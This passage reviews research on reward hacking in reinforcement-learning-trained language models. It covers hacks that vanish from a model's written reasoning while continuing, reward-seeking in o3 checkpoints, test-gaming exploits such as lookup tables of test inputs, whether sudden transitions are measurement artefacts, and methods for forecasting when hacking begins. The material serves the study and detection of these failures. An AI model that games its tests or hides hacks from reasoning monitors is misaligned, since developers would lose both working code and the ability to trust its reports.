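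In a second difference from Anthropic's result, the documents alone raised the misbehaviour scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such rise. Some of the open models' later misbehaviour may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from learning to cheat.

The replication offers little evidence on whether hacking and misbehaviour rise together. Golechha and colleagues tested every checkpoint in only one run. For the others, they chose a checkpoint just after hacking peaked, which cannot show what happened before then. Some of their long runs also collapsed, with reward falling almost to zero before the model learned to hack again, more robustly than before, so a developer who stopped monitoring at the collapse would have missed the second rise. They have no explanation for this pattern.

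### Hacks that the model stops mentioning

Many reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of cheating. If training also acts on that reasoning, the signs can disappear while the cheating continues. Google estimated the size of this effect by analysing an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run after the reasoning was hidden, the rate at which the model mentioned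 hacks stayed about the same, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

Suppose the model began with 100 hacks and the 26 per cent rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in hacks. Silent hacks would then rise from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would fall from 89 to 80. Since open hacks would fall by only a tenth, most of the 61 per cent drop in suspicious vocabulary would come from the model writing less about its hacks. A developer who counted suspicious words would conclude that hacking was declining, even though the number of hacks had grown by about a quarter.

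A KL penalty may have a similar effect. Golechha and colleagues compared two runs of Olmo 7B that differed only in the KL penalty. Both hacked at similar rates, but with the higher penalty the model more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. They saw the same pattern in the 32B model, but did not repeat either comparison with other random seeds. A hack rate based on the model's own account of its work can therefore fall, or appear to start late, because the model describes its work differently.

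### Reward-seeking during OpenAI's o3 run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tests whether a model increasingly does whatever it believes its grader will reward. It examines four checkpoints, from early to late, of the reinforcement learning that gave OpenAI's o3 model its capabilities. This was a full-scale production run with no planted loophole, and none of the checkpoints had safety training.

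The method changes a model's beliefs about its grader and measures the effect on its behaviour. The researchers train one copy of a checkpoint on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards completing the task, and another on documents in which it rewards honesty. A model that is not trying to satisfy the grader should behave the same way after either set. An early checkpoint behaved as a task-completion grader would reward 40 per cent of the time after the first set of documents and 24 per cent after the second. A later checkpoint was far more sensitive, with a rate of only 9 per cent after the honesty documents.

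The researchers also tested the method on a version of GPT-OSS-120B known to hack rewards. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 per cent on average, compared with 33 per cent for the unmodified model. This suggests that the method detects the tendency that reward-hacking training produces. Apollo Research concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training. The four checkpoints show an increase, but they are too few to tell whether it was gradual or sudden.

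Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin at the right-hand end of every level. It learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin, but the two behaviors looked the same while the coin stayed there. Similarly, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves well as long as the grader is accurate. If it learns of a flaw in the grader, it could start hacking abruptly, even if its tendency to seek reward had grown gradually.

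### Stronger products mostly hack less

Benchmarks of released models mostly show the opposite trend from the simulators. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found a larger gap between visible and hidden test scores in weaker models. The gap never reached zero, even in the strongest models, and it did not suddenly widen at any capability level. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the trend comes from differences in hidden test scores. Deliberate exploits were rare, and most failures came from features that worked separately but not together. The trend therefore mainly reflects stronger models writing better programs.

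Gabor and colleagues expanded EvilGenie in May 2026 to compare ten models with the same tools. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, hacking fell as the share of problems solved rose. Across all ten models, hacking showed no significant trend over time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked far more than the others on problems with sound tests, while o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more on problems with faulty tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not hack on any of about 150 problems, but a true rate of up to 2 per cent could still produce that result.

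Gabor and colleagues warn that hacking may have moved to harder tasks instead of declining. If every model hacked one in ten of the problems it could not solve, a model that solved half the benchmark would hack 5 per cent of it, and one that solved 90 per cent would hack 1 per cent. On problems hard enough that the stronger model solved only half, its rate would return to 5 per cent. SpecBench provides some evidence of this kind. The worst gaps (the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

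Released models differ in their data, training rewards and safeguards as well as in capability. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, trained every network in a simulator on the same flawed reward, so a difference in true reward could only come from the network or from chance. Çağatan and Zhao point out that the recipes for released models are proprietary, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of optimising a reward. A benchmark also gives the finished model no reward, so it measures habits that the model acquired elsewhere.

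Developers' fixes can make reward hacking fall from one released model to the next, even when longer reinforcement learning increases it in each. Suppose a company's first model hacks 4 per cent of tasks after a short stage of reinforcement learning and 12 per cent after a long one. The company releases the long-trained version, closes the loopholes it found, and builds a more capable successor that hacks 3 per cent of tasks after a short stage and 9 per cent after a long one. If the company again releases the long-trained version, hacking falls from 12 to 9 per cent between releases. Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent.

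SpecBench can also vary optimisation power without changing the model. A search procedure asks a coding agent for many versions of a program and keeps the one that passes the most visible tests. In one run, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It later wrote the lookup table of test inputs, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search chose the table. The true reward fell from 43 per cent to zero in a single selection, as it does when a stronger optimiser moves from one corner of the polytope to another.

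These cases were not typical. Across all the runs, longer searches did not remove the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. More thorough visible tests helped on some tasks but not on others. Adding tests that combine features cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but fuller test coverage widened the gap on the compiler by 25 points.

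## Whether the sharp transitions are real or produced by measurement

Researchers who call a fall in true reward sudden may mean that the measured score changed steeply, that the policy's underlying skill or strategy changed steeply, or that nobody could have predicted the change from earlier results. Each of these claims can be true without the others. A solar eclipse is sudden, but astronomers predict it to the second. A pupil's spelling can improve steadily all year while her share of perfect tests stays at zero for months and then rises sharply.

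The dispute began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from small models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of the reported jumps came from how researchers scored the models. Schaeffer and colleagues studied useful abilities, but their reasoning applies to any exploit that has several parts.

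### How an all-or-nothing score can create a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues start from the observation that a language model's average error on each token (a word or part of a word) tends to fall smoothly as the model grows. As an illustration, they let a model with $N$ parameters choose each token correctly with probability

$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ is negative. Many benchmarks give credit only for a perfect answer. If the answer has $L$ tokens and the errors are independent, the model earns credit with probability $p^L$, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. A small test set makes this worse by recording a low success rate as zero, and a wide gap between model sizes can hide most of the climb.

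Suppose an exploit needs five steps. The agent has to find the test file, work out what it checks, write a replacement, get it to run, and submit the result without breaking anything else. Each step succeeds with probability $q$.

| $q$ | Average number of steps that succeed | Whole exploit succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 33% |
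| 0.9 | 4.5 | 59% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 77% |

If an exploit requires five independent steps that each succeed with probability $q$, the whole exploit succeeds with probability $q^5$. As $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.95, this probability rises from 3 to 77 per cent. The first increase of 0.05 in $q$ adds 1.9 percentage points and the last adds 18.3. At $q = 0.3$, a developer who watched 100 attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of seeing no successful exploit, and might conclude that the model could not carry out the exploit.

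Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they counted only exact answers to four-digit additions, the ability seemed to appear abruptly. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size, and with more test questions even the small models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92 per cent of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image networks seem to gain a new ability abruptly by counting only the images with a reconstruction error below a chosen cut-off, although the error itself fell smoothly with network size.

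"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" does not claim that every jump is an artifact, and its explanation, that all-or-nothing scores can make gradual change look sudden, only partly covers reward hacking. The secret word in Prime Intellect's experiment has one part, so the hack rate estimates the probability of using it. The true reward in the traffic simulator depends on commute time, which is continuous. A jump in either measure therefore cannot come from an all-or-nothing score.

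Even when an exploit has several parts, a score that counts only complete exploits delays the rise more than it sharpens it. Suppose an exploit has five steps, and every training update multiplies the odds of each step by the same factor, as in the takeoff formula for planted hacks, with the speed $k$ at 0.23. A single step then takes 19 updates to go from 10 to 90 per cent. The whole exploit goes from 10 to 90 per cent while each step goes from 63 to 98 per cent, which takes 14 updates. With fifty steps, it would still take more than 13. A much steeper rise than this has to come from the steps themselves. The calculation assumes that the steps improve together. In reinforcement learning, however, a partial exploit may earn nothing and so may not improve until a complete one succeeds.

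### Gaps between sizes, axes and single runs

Other features of an experiment can make a gradual change look steep. The two largest GPT-3 models in the test differ in size by a factor of 26, so any change between them looks like a single jump. Pan and colleagues spaced their network sizes more closely, but they marked the transitions as lines on plots without a statistical test and did not report how many runs they trained at each size.

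Researchers usually plot model size on a logarithmic axis when it spans several orders of magnitude, which can make a steady decline look like a sudden drop. Suppose that the true reward is 80 with one million parameters and falls by 5 points for each million added. At 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million parameters it is 80, 75, 65, 45 and 5, so each doubling lowers the reward by twice as much as the one before. The same scores form a straight line on a linear axis. A developer who doubles the size of each new model will still lose 40 points in the last doubling, so the sudden drop fairly represents that developer's risk.

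A single run at each size can also suggest a critical size that does not exist. Suppose that five networks of increasing size have a 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent chance of learning a hack. With one run each, there is a 57 per cent chance that the smaller networks will all be honest and the larger ones will all hack. The plot would then appear to show a threshold, even though size affects only the probability of hacking, which rises evenly.

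Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found this kind of chance effect in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small language models from hundreds of random seeds. On a counting task, with the same data and settings, one seed's scores rose steadily with model size, while another's stayed low and then jumped.

### Thresholds for onset

Researchers who study hacking over the course of training must also choose the hack rate at which they consider it to have begun. MacDiarmid and colleagues used 2 per cent, and Deng and colleagues used 50 per cent. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on weak tests with three loopholes and required a hack rate of at least 25 per cent at two successive evaluations.

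The takeoff formula shows how much these choices matter. The table lists how many updates pass between a hack crossing each threshold and reaching the halfway point. The fast hack is as fast as the secret words, and the slow one is roughly as fast as the rigid format that Wang and colleagues rewarded.

| Threshold | Study | Fast hack ($k = 0.23$) | Slow hack ($k = 0.004$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | MacDiarmid and colleagues | 17 | About 970 |
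| 25%, ignoring the repeat check | Beigi and colleagues | 5 | About 275 |
| 50% | Deng and colleagues | 0 | 0 |

The choice hardly matters for the fast hack, but it moves the slow hack's onset by more than the length of most training runs in these experiments.

Wang and colleagues reported onset ranges that show the same contrast in real runs. The range is 142 steps wide for the rigid format but at most 46 for the other five hacks, which therefore began at a fairly definite time. The gap between two thresholds measures sharpness, so reporting the time from 10 to 90 per cent gives more information than reporting a single onset.

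Some criteria for onset depend on more than the hack rate. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers, or once correct answers fall below half the starting model's rate. Under the first test, a hack rate of 11 per cent is enough if 10 per cent of answers are correct, but the hack rate must reach 46 per cent if 45 per cent are correct. The criteria suit their purpose of finding out whether hacking has displaced honest work, but a run on hard problems can reach onset earlier than a run on easy ones even if the hack spreads at the same speed.

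### Averages that hide jumps

Repeating each run guards against chance results, but reporting only the average can hide real jumps. Suppose ten runs each go from never hacking to always hacking in a single step, the first at step 10, the second at step 20, and so on up to step 100. The average hack rate then rises by 10 percentage points every ten steps, in an almost straight line, although no individual run has a hack rate between 0 and 100 per cent.

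Zhao and colleagues observed something similar when they varied the size of models that had to add numbers longer than any in their training data. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, those that had learned the general method and those that had failed. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average rose much more gradually because the share of successful runs grew gradually. Pan and colleagues and their critics could therefore both be partly right about a simulator like the traffic one. Each trained network may do one thing or the other, while the probability of each changes smoothly with size.

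Averaging over tasks can also hide sharp transitions within a single run. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits a model's smooth overall loss into losses on groups of similar examples, and finds abrupt improvements in these groups throughout training. The smooth curves from gold-model experiments could hide similar changes.

*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that averaging over easy and hard tasks can also create an apparent threshold, even if progress on each group is smooth.

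### Whether the underlying behaviour changes suddenly

The best reply to the measurement argument is that some policies change what they do as well as how well they do it. In the highway merge, the car joins the traffic under one policy and parks under the other. However, a policy could also fall between these, for example by waiting ten seconds or a minute before merging, and Pan and colleagues do not report whether networks of intermediate size learned such policies.

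For language models, Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. A bad choice of metric is unlikely to make all of them jump at once.

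Zhao and colleagues tested more directly whether the metric produces the sharp transitions. They replaced exact-match scoring of additions with a continuous error based on the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the runs still fell into two groups. They then reset the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds and retrained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the data, some copies learned to answer in the required format and others did not, and the two groups remained distinct under a continuous loss. When the questions made up more than 20 per cent, every copy learned the format.

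*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) sets a stricter standard, under which an ability counts as emergent only if it improves sharply on several tasks at once and the improvement tracks some structure that the model has learned. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model comes close to meeting the first condition, because it began to misbehave on unrelated tests at about the point when it began to hack. The replication in open models found a much less consistent link between hacking and other misbehavior.

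Variation between whole runs is better evidence of a real transition than variation between rollouts. Variation between rollouts peaks as a hack takes over, much as fluctuations peak near a transition in physics, but any yes-or-no outcome varies most when both results are about equally likely. The peak in Prime Intellect's runs would therefore appear whether the word took 20 steps to spread or 2,000. In whole runs, Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic agents differed widely from seed to seed near the critical penalty and hardly at all just above it, as one would expect if each run ended in one of two distinct policies.

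Beigi and colleagues found evidence that gradual change underlies a sudden transition. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with GRPO and regularly asked it, for each program in a fixed set, whether the program solved the task, whether the weak tests would accept it, and what trick, if any, would get it through. Other language models graded the replies. The model's scores on the three questions passed the researchers' threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103, but sustained hacking began only at about step 164. The skills needed for hacking therefore developed over more than a hundred steps in which hacking was still uncommon.

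Their definition of a hack also makes the change look more abrupt than it was. A program counts as a hack if it scores at least 80 per cent on the weak tests and less than 10 per cent on the full ones. Programs that did well on the weak tests but scored between 10 and 80 per cent on the full ones became more common before hacks did. The pass rate on the full tests peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and ended at 12 per cent, so the true reward began to fall some 60 steps before the reported onset.

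Beigi and colleagues also found that a model that had hacked before and since trained on the full tests returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps instead of 164. This suggests that a skill can persist while the hack rate is close to zero, although some of the speed-up may come from starting at a hack rate of 3 per cent.

### A direct test on misaligned behaviour

Earlier studies of emergent misalignment had reported that training a model on narrowly harmful data makes it misbehave abruptly in other areas, and that a little good data reverses the change. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined these claims in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. During training, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another language model grade the answers.

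Misbehaviour rose sharply in the first phase, and just 40 examples of safe advice brought it down. It then stayed low even when the risky advice returned. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. The apparent suddenness had depended partly on an irrelevant difference in length, which no change of metric would have revealed.

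They also looked for a sharp turn in the direction of the trained weights, which earlier work had taken as a sign of a transition inside the model. The turn appeared at about step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, and it did not consistently match the changes in behaviour.

Rao and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks a smooth, well-calibrated measure, so the usual remedy for all-or-nothing scoring is not available. Their own measure counts an answer as misaligned only if the grader gives it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. Plotting the average raw grades as well would at least show whether the answers were getting worse before they counted as misaligned. The training was also supervised, with no reward to exploit, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

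### Whether anyone could have predicted the change

Even if a skill grows smoothly, the developer may still be surprised. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that people often care about the all-or-nothing outcome, which may be impossible to predict from a smoother measure. Researchers may also find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, which makes the change look more predictable than it was.

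The objection is especially strong for reward hacking. To track the average number of steps that succeed in the five-step exploit, a developer would have to know what the steps are, and a developer who knew them could probably close the loophole. When the exploit is unknown, its overall success rate may be the only thing anyone can observe, and by the time successes are visible, each step already succeeds more than half the time. The damage also comes only from the complete exploit, since a model that can carry out four of the five steps has not yet tampered with any tests.

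Other evidence suggests that sudden changes can be predictable. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a finding that some abilities appear once a model's pre-training loss falls below a certain level, whether or not the metric is continuous. If that level is the same for models of different sizes, a developer could watch the loss, which falls smoothly, and anticipate the jump. In the secret-word runs, the common words took off close to the times the takeoff formula gives.

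Because of chance, runs with identical settings do not have identical onsets, so the onset in a particular run may be hard to predict even when the typical onset is not. Deng and colleagues predicted the median onset to within 11.3 per cent on average.

### Experiments that could settle the question

In the simulators, researchers could train networks at more sizes across one of the gaps where the true reward appears to jump. If the networks on either side of the gap differ in size by a factor of 2.8, seven sizes, each about 19 per cent larger than the last, would span the gap. Training 30 networks at each size would take 210 runs. In the highway merge, the researchers would record how long the car waits on the slip road in each run, without averaging across runs.

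If the wait before merging lengthens gradually with network size in most runs, the apparent jump came from the spacing of the sizes tested. If nearly every car either merges promptly or never merges, and the share that never merge grows gradually, the change in behaviour is real but there is no critical size. If nearly all the runs switch between the same two sizes, there is a sharp transition at a critical size. The researchers could then train the small networks to imitate the policy that never merges. If the small networks can learn it, the larger ones were only better at finding the hack.

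Testing this in language models requires a hack whose parts researchers can count separately. Prime Intellect's environment could reward an answer only if it contains five chosen words. The share of answers with all five is an all-or-nothing score, and the average number of those words per answer is a smooth one. If both jump at the same step, the metric is not causing the jump. If the average climbs long before the share does, the five-step account is right, at least for hacks of this kind. At $0.64 a run, 200 repeats would cost about $130.

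The two experiments test whether the change is predictable only if the researchers publish a forecast, based on the smaller networks or the first steps of training, before running the rest.

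## Forecasting when reward hacking will begin

The easiest forecasts use only measurements of the untrained model. The simplest is the starting hack rate, which a developer can get by sampling a few thousand answers and counting the hacks. Prime Intellect found that this rate predicts the onset of hacking, but Deng and colleagues found that the rate alone is not enough to predict it.

### What the starting rate can predict

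In the secret-word runs, Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word and kept the model, prompt, learning rate and batch size the same. Deng and colleagues mostly kept the starting policy the same and changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem. Recipes with the same starting policy have the same starting rate, so that rate cannot explain why their onsets differ. Deng and colleagues also found that a policy with a higher starting rate can take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate, but two policies may also differ in how many problems they solve honestly.

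In the takeoff formula for planted hacks, the wait depends on both the starting rate $p_0$ and the speed of growth $k$. In the secret-word runs, $k$ was almost the same for the two common words, so which one took off first depended on $p_0$. A new recipe changes $k$. Doubling $k$ halves the wait, and for a hack that starts at 1 per cent, the starting rate would have to rise to about 9 per cent to have the same effect. Prime Intellect's runs with different visible rewards agree with this, since the halfway point moved although the rewarded word stayed the same.

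Lyu and colleagues kept the recipe fixed but varied the judge, the difficulty of the problems and how often the model produced each pattern. They predicted onset from exposure, the number of rewarded hacks per step that a pattern should earn at the start. In six runs they planted only two patterns, choosing them so that the model wrote one more often but the judge accepted the other more often. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take hold first in all six runs, while the starting rate alone was wrong in two and the acceptance rate alone in four. Before these runs, they recorded a range of steps that they gave a 90% chance of containing the onset. All six onsets fell inside it, though each came before the middle of the range.

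The exposure at which patterns took hold on hard problems did not predict what would happen on easier ones. Patterns took hold on hard problems at exposures as low as 1.9 rewarded answers per step, but on easy problems even patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 never did, because most honest answers also earned the reward.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Did the starting rate predict onset? |
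|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | The rewarded word | Model, prompt, learning rate, batch size | Yes, for words above about 1% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Judge, planted patterns, difficulty | Base model, learning rate, batch size | Only when multiplied by the acceptance rate, and only on hard problems |
| Deng and colleagues | Problem order, learning rate, answers per problem, model size | Pool of problems | No |

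The studies also imply different formulas. In the secret-word runs, doubling the starting rate saved three to five steps, which fits the takeoff formula, where each doubling saves a fixed number of steps. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait, as one would expect if hacking takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewarded hacks. The patterns that took hold in the main runs had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded hacks by then. A developer cannot easily tell in advance which formula applies to a new run, and so has reason to learn the dynamics from small runs first.

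### Simulating a run before carrying it out

SimHack, the simulator that Deng and colleagues built, learns from a few runs of a small model and then forecasts runs that nobody has carried out. It ignores the model's weights. For each training problem it tracks only the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct answer, a hack, and anything else. It gets the starting probabilities by sampling the untrained model, and then repeats four operations:

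1. It looks up in the recipe which problems come next and how many answers the model will write to each.
2. It draws that many outcomes at random from each problem's current probabilities.
3. It scores each outcome against the others on the same problem, as GRPO does, so a hack counts for most when the rest of its group fails.
4. It shifts the odds of a correct answer and of a hack on every problem, including problems that were not in the batch.

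The last operation lets hacking spread from one problem to another. Each problem has two sets of learned numbers, one for how strongly its outcomes affect other problems and one for how strongly it responds to theirs. The shifts also scale with the learning rate and carry some momentum from earlier steps. Fitting the simulator means choosing the learned numbers that make the outcomes recorded in the small runs as likely as possible.

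Suppose the model starts with a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem, a 1 per cent chance of hacking it and a 79 per cent chance of doing neither. If training multiplies the odds of solving it by 1.65 and the odds of hacking it by 20, both relative to doing neither, the chances become 25, 15 and 60 per cent. The simulator uses these new chances when it next samples an answer to the problem. Running the simulation 100 times gives a spread of possible onsets.

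For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B with the same recipe. They then used it to make forecasts for eight recipes on the larger Qwen3-4B, using LeetCode problems where the model can replace the function that tests its code. To check the forecasts, they trained Qwen3-4B ten times with each recipe. The alternative forecast used five real runs of the target recipe to predict the other five.

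| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Average loss for the early end of the range (20th percentile) | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and real onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |

SimHack can beat a forecast from five real runs of the same recipe partly because of how the comparison works. The two groups of five come from the same ten runs, so if one group has the runs that start hacking late, the other has the ones that start early. A forecast that exactly matched the middle of all ten runs would have roughly half the error of the five-run forecast. SimHack's error is also about half, so it did nearly as well as this test could show, but a forecast from ten real runs would have done about as well.

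The recipe with the lowest learning rate also provides little evidence about timing. Both methods have an error of exactly zero on it, presumably because no run reached onset and the researchers record the last step in that case. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 per cent. A cautious developer would care most about the early end of the range, where SimHack did better than the five runs on four recipes and worse on three.

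The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for an average run of the larger model, so the method saves compute once a developer wants to compare more than about three recipes. That total excludes estimating the starting probabilities, and Deng and colleagues do not say how much compute that took. They sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million in all, roughly twenty times as many as a typical run of the larger model generates. A developer has to do this only once for each starting model.

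Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose a curriculum, the order in which the model sees its training problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and trained the model on them. Hacking began 96.6 per cent later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the share of correct answers before it began was 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms. They did not train on the other hand-made orders, so some of the delay may come from the designs themselves and not from using SimHack to choose among them.

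Training on easy problems first, a common practice, led to hacking earlier than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for the end, when few honest answers compete with a hack. They also used the learned numbers to find which problems spread hacking most. In a second environment, where the prompt shows some of the tests, one answer to the top-ranked problem returned stored results for three grid sizes and zero for everything else. Wrong programs that passed the visible tests by chance were more common at first, but hard-coded answers like this one eventually dominated training.

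SimHack's learned parameters are specific to individual problems, so it cannot forecast a run on problems outside the pool it was fitted to. It also needs a detector that labels whether each answer is a hack, so the developer must already know the loophole. The hack must also appear in the small runs. In the highway merge, only the larger networks learned to stop on the slip road, so a simulator fitted to the smaller ones would have had no examples of that policy to extrapolate from.

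### Questioning the model during training

During a run, the developer can also look for skills that hacking requires. Beigi and colleagues call these skills together PRIME, for "proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation". Their coding model learned to judge correctness, then to predict what the weak tests would accept, and then to explain how a trick works, well before sustained hacking started at about step 164.

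To forecast hacking, they combined the three skills into one score. Among programs that pass the weak tests but fail the full ones, the score is the share for which the model's replies earned at least 4 out of 5 on all three skills. Sustained hacking was about 40 steps away when the score reached about 0.35, and about 20 steps away when it reached 0.55.

They then grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by current hack rate and by score. The table shows the hack rate 20 steps later.

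| Hack rate now | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hardly hacked but had a high score went on to hack more than checkpoints that were already hacking but had a low score. The score therefore adds information beyond the current hack rate, but it may not add much beyond the step number. Both the score and the hack rate rise during training, so among checkpoints that hardly hack, those with a high score are probably the later ones. A developer who knew from a previous run that hacking starts near step 164 might make the same forecast by counting steps. Beigi and colleagues did not test this, and a test would require runs in which hacking starts at clearly different steps.

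Their comparison of models gives mixed evidence. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended training with a score of 0.10 and hacked in only 8 per cent of its answers. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached scores of 0.62 and 0.78 and hack rates of 48 and 65 per cent. But Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score, 0.82, and the same hack rate as the 7-billion-parameter model. A threshold learned from one model may therefore mislead when applied to another.

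Beigi and colleagues also looked for the skills in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. For each skill, they took the average activations on programs where the model's replies scored high and subtracted the average where they scored low. This gives a direction in activation space, and activations further along it indicate more of the skill. The directions separated high-scoring from low-scoring replies with AUROCs of 85 to 90 per cent. Measured this way, the three skills appeared at about steps 22, 43 and 96, only a few steps before they showed in the replies.

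The directions give less extra warning than they appear to, because the researchers computed them at step 200, after hacking had begun, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. A developer watching a first run would not have them yet. Removing the three directions from the activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy fell only from 61 to 59 per cent, which suggests that the model uses them when it hacks. Removing them also produced more ordinary failures.

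### Relapse after honest training

The skills remained after the hacking declined. At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40 per cent, Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the full tests. The hack rate fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and then to 3 per cent, while the score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they restored the weak tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps.

The starting rate of 3 per cent accounts for much of this speed. In the original run, the hack rate rose from 25 to 40 per cent in about 16 steps. On the same growth curve, going from 3 to 25 per cent would take some 45 to 55 steps, depending on whether growth levels off at 65 or 100 per cent. The relapse was at least twice as fast as the starting rate alone would predict, although the original growth curve is estimated from only two points. Two models with the same starting rate can therefore reach onset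 at different times if one has hacked before.

Closing some of the loopholes did not remove the skills either. When the researchers blocked two of the three tricks, the model switched to the third. Sixty steps later, it used that trick in 49 to 61 per cent of answers, depending on which one remained. Its replies about the remaining trick improved 12 to 17 steps before it began using the trick more often. Only a random reward brought the score back down, to about 0.15 after 70 steps.

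### Estimating hacks too rare to observe

Both the starting rate and SimHack need hacks that are common enough to count. EleutherAI tried to estimate rarer ones with importance sampling, which draws samples from an altered model that hacks more often and then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the altered model $q$ writes $m$ opening passages of reasoning, $y_1$ to $y_m$, and the original model $p$ continues each one. If $E_i$ is 1 when the continuation ends in a hack and 0 otherwise, the estimated hack rate of the original model is

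$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

If each passage is 10,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, and a tenth of the continuations hack, the estimated hacking rate is one in 100,000. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 answers to find one such hack.

To get natural-looking passages, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on hacks without any reasoning, then let the copy reason before answering. The model under study, GPT-OSS-20b, learned to hack by imitating examples, so the results do not come from a policy that discovered its own hacks. EleutherAI chose fine-tuning over reinforcement learning because it allowed more experiments and gave a more predictable learning curve.

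| Training step | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in a billion | 2.9 in 10,000 |
| 15 | 5 in 100 million | 4.5 in 1,000 |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The early estimates were too low by factors of up to about 100,000, and two later ones exceeded 100 per cent. In a training run with 256 answers per step, the first hack would be expected after more than a million steps based on the first estimate, but after about 13 based on the measured rate. A developer who trusted the first estimate would wrongly conclude that the run was safe.

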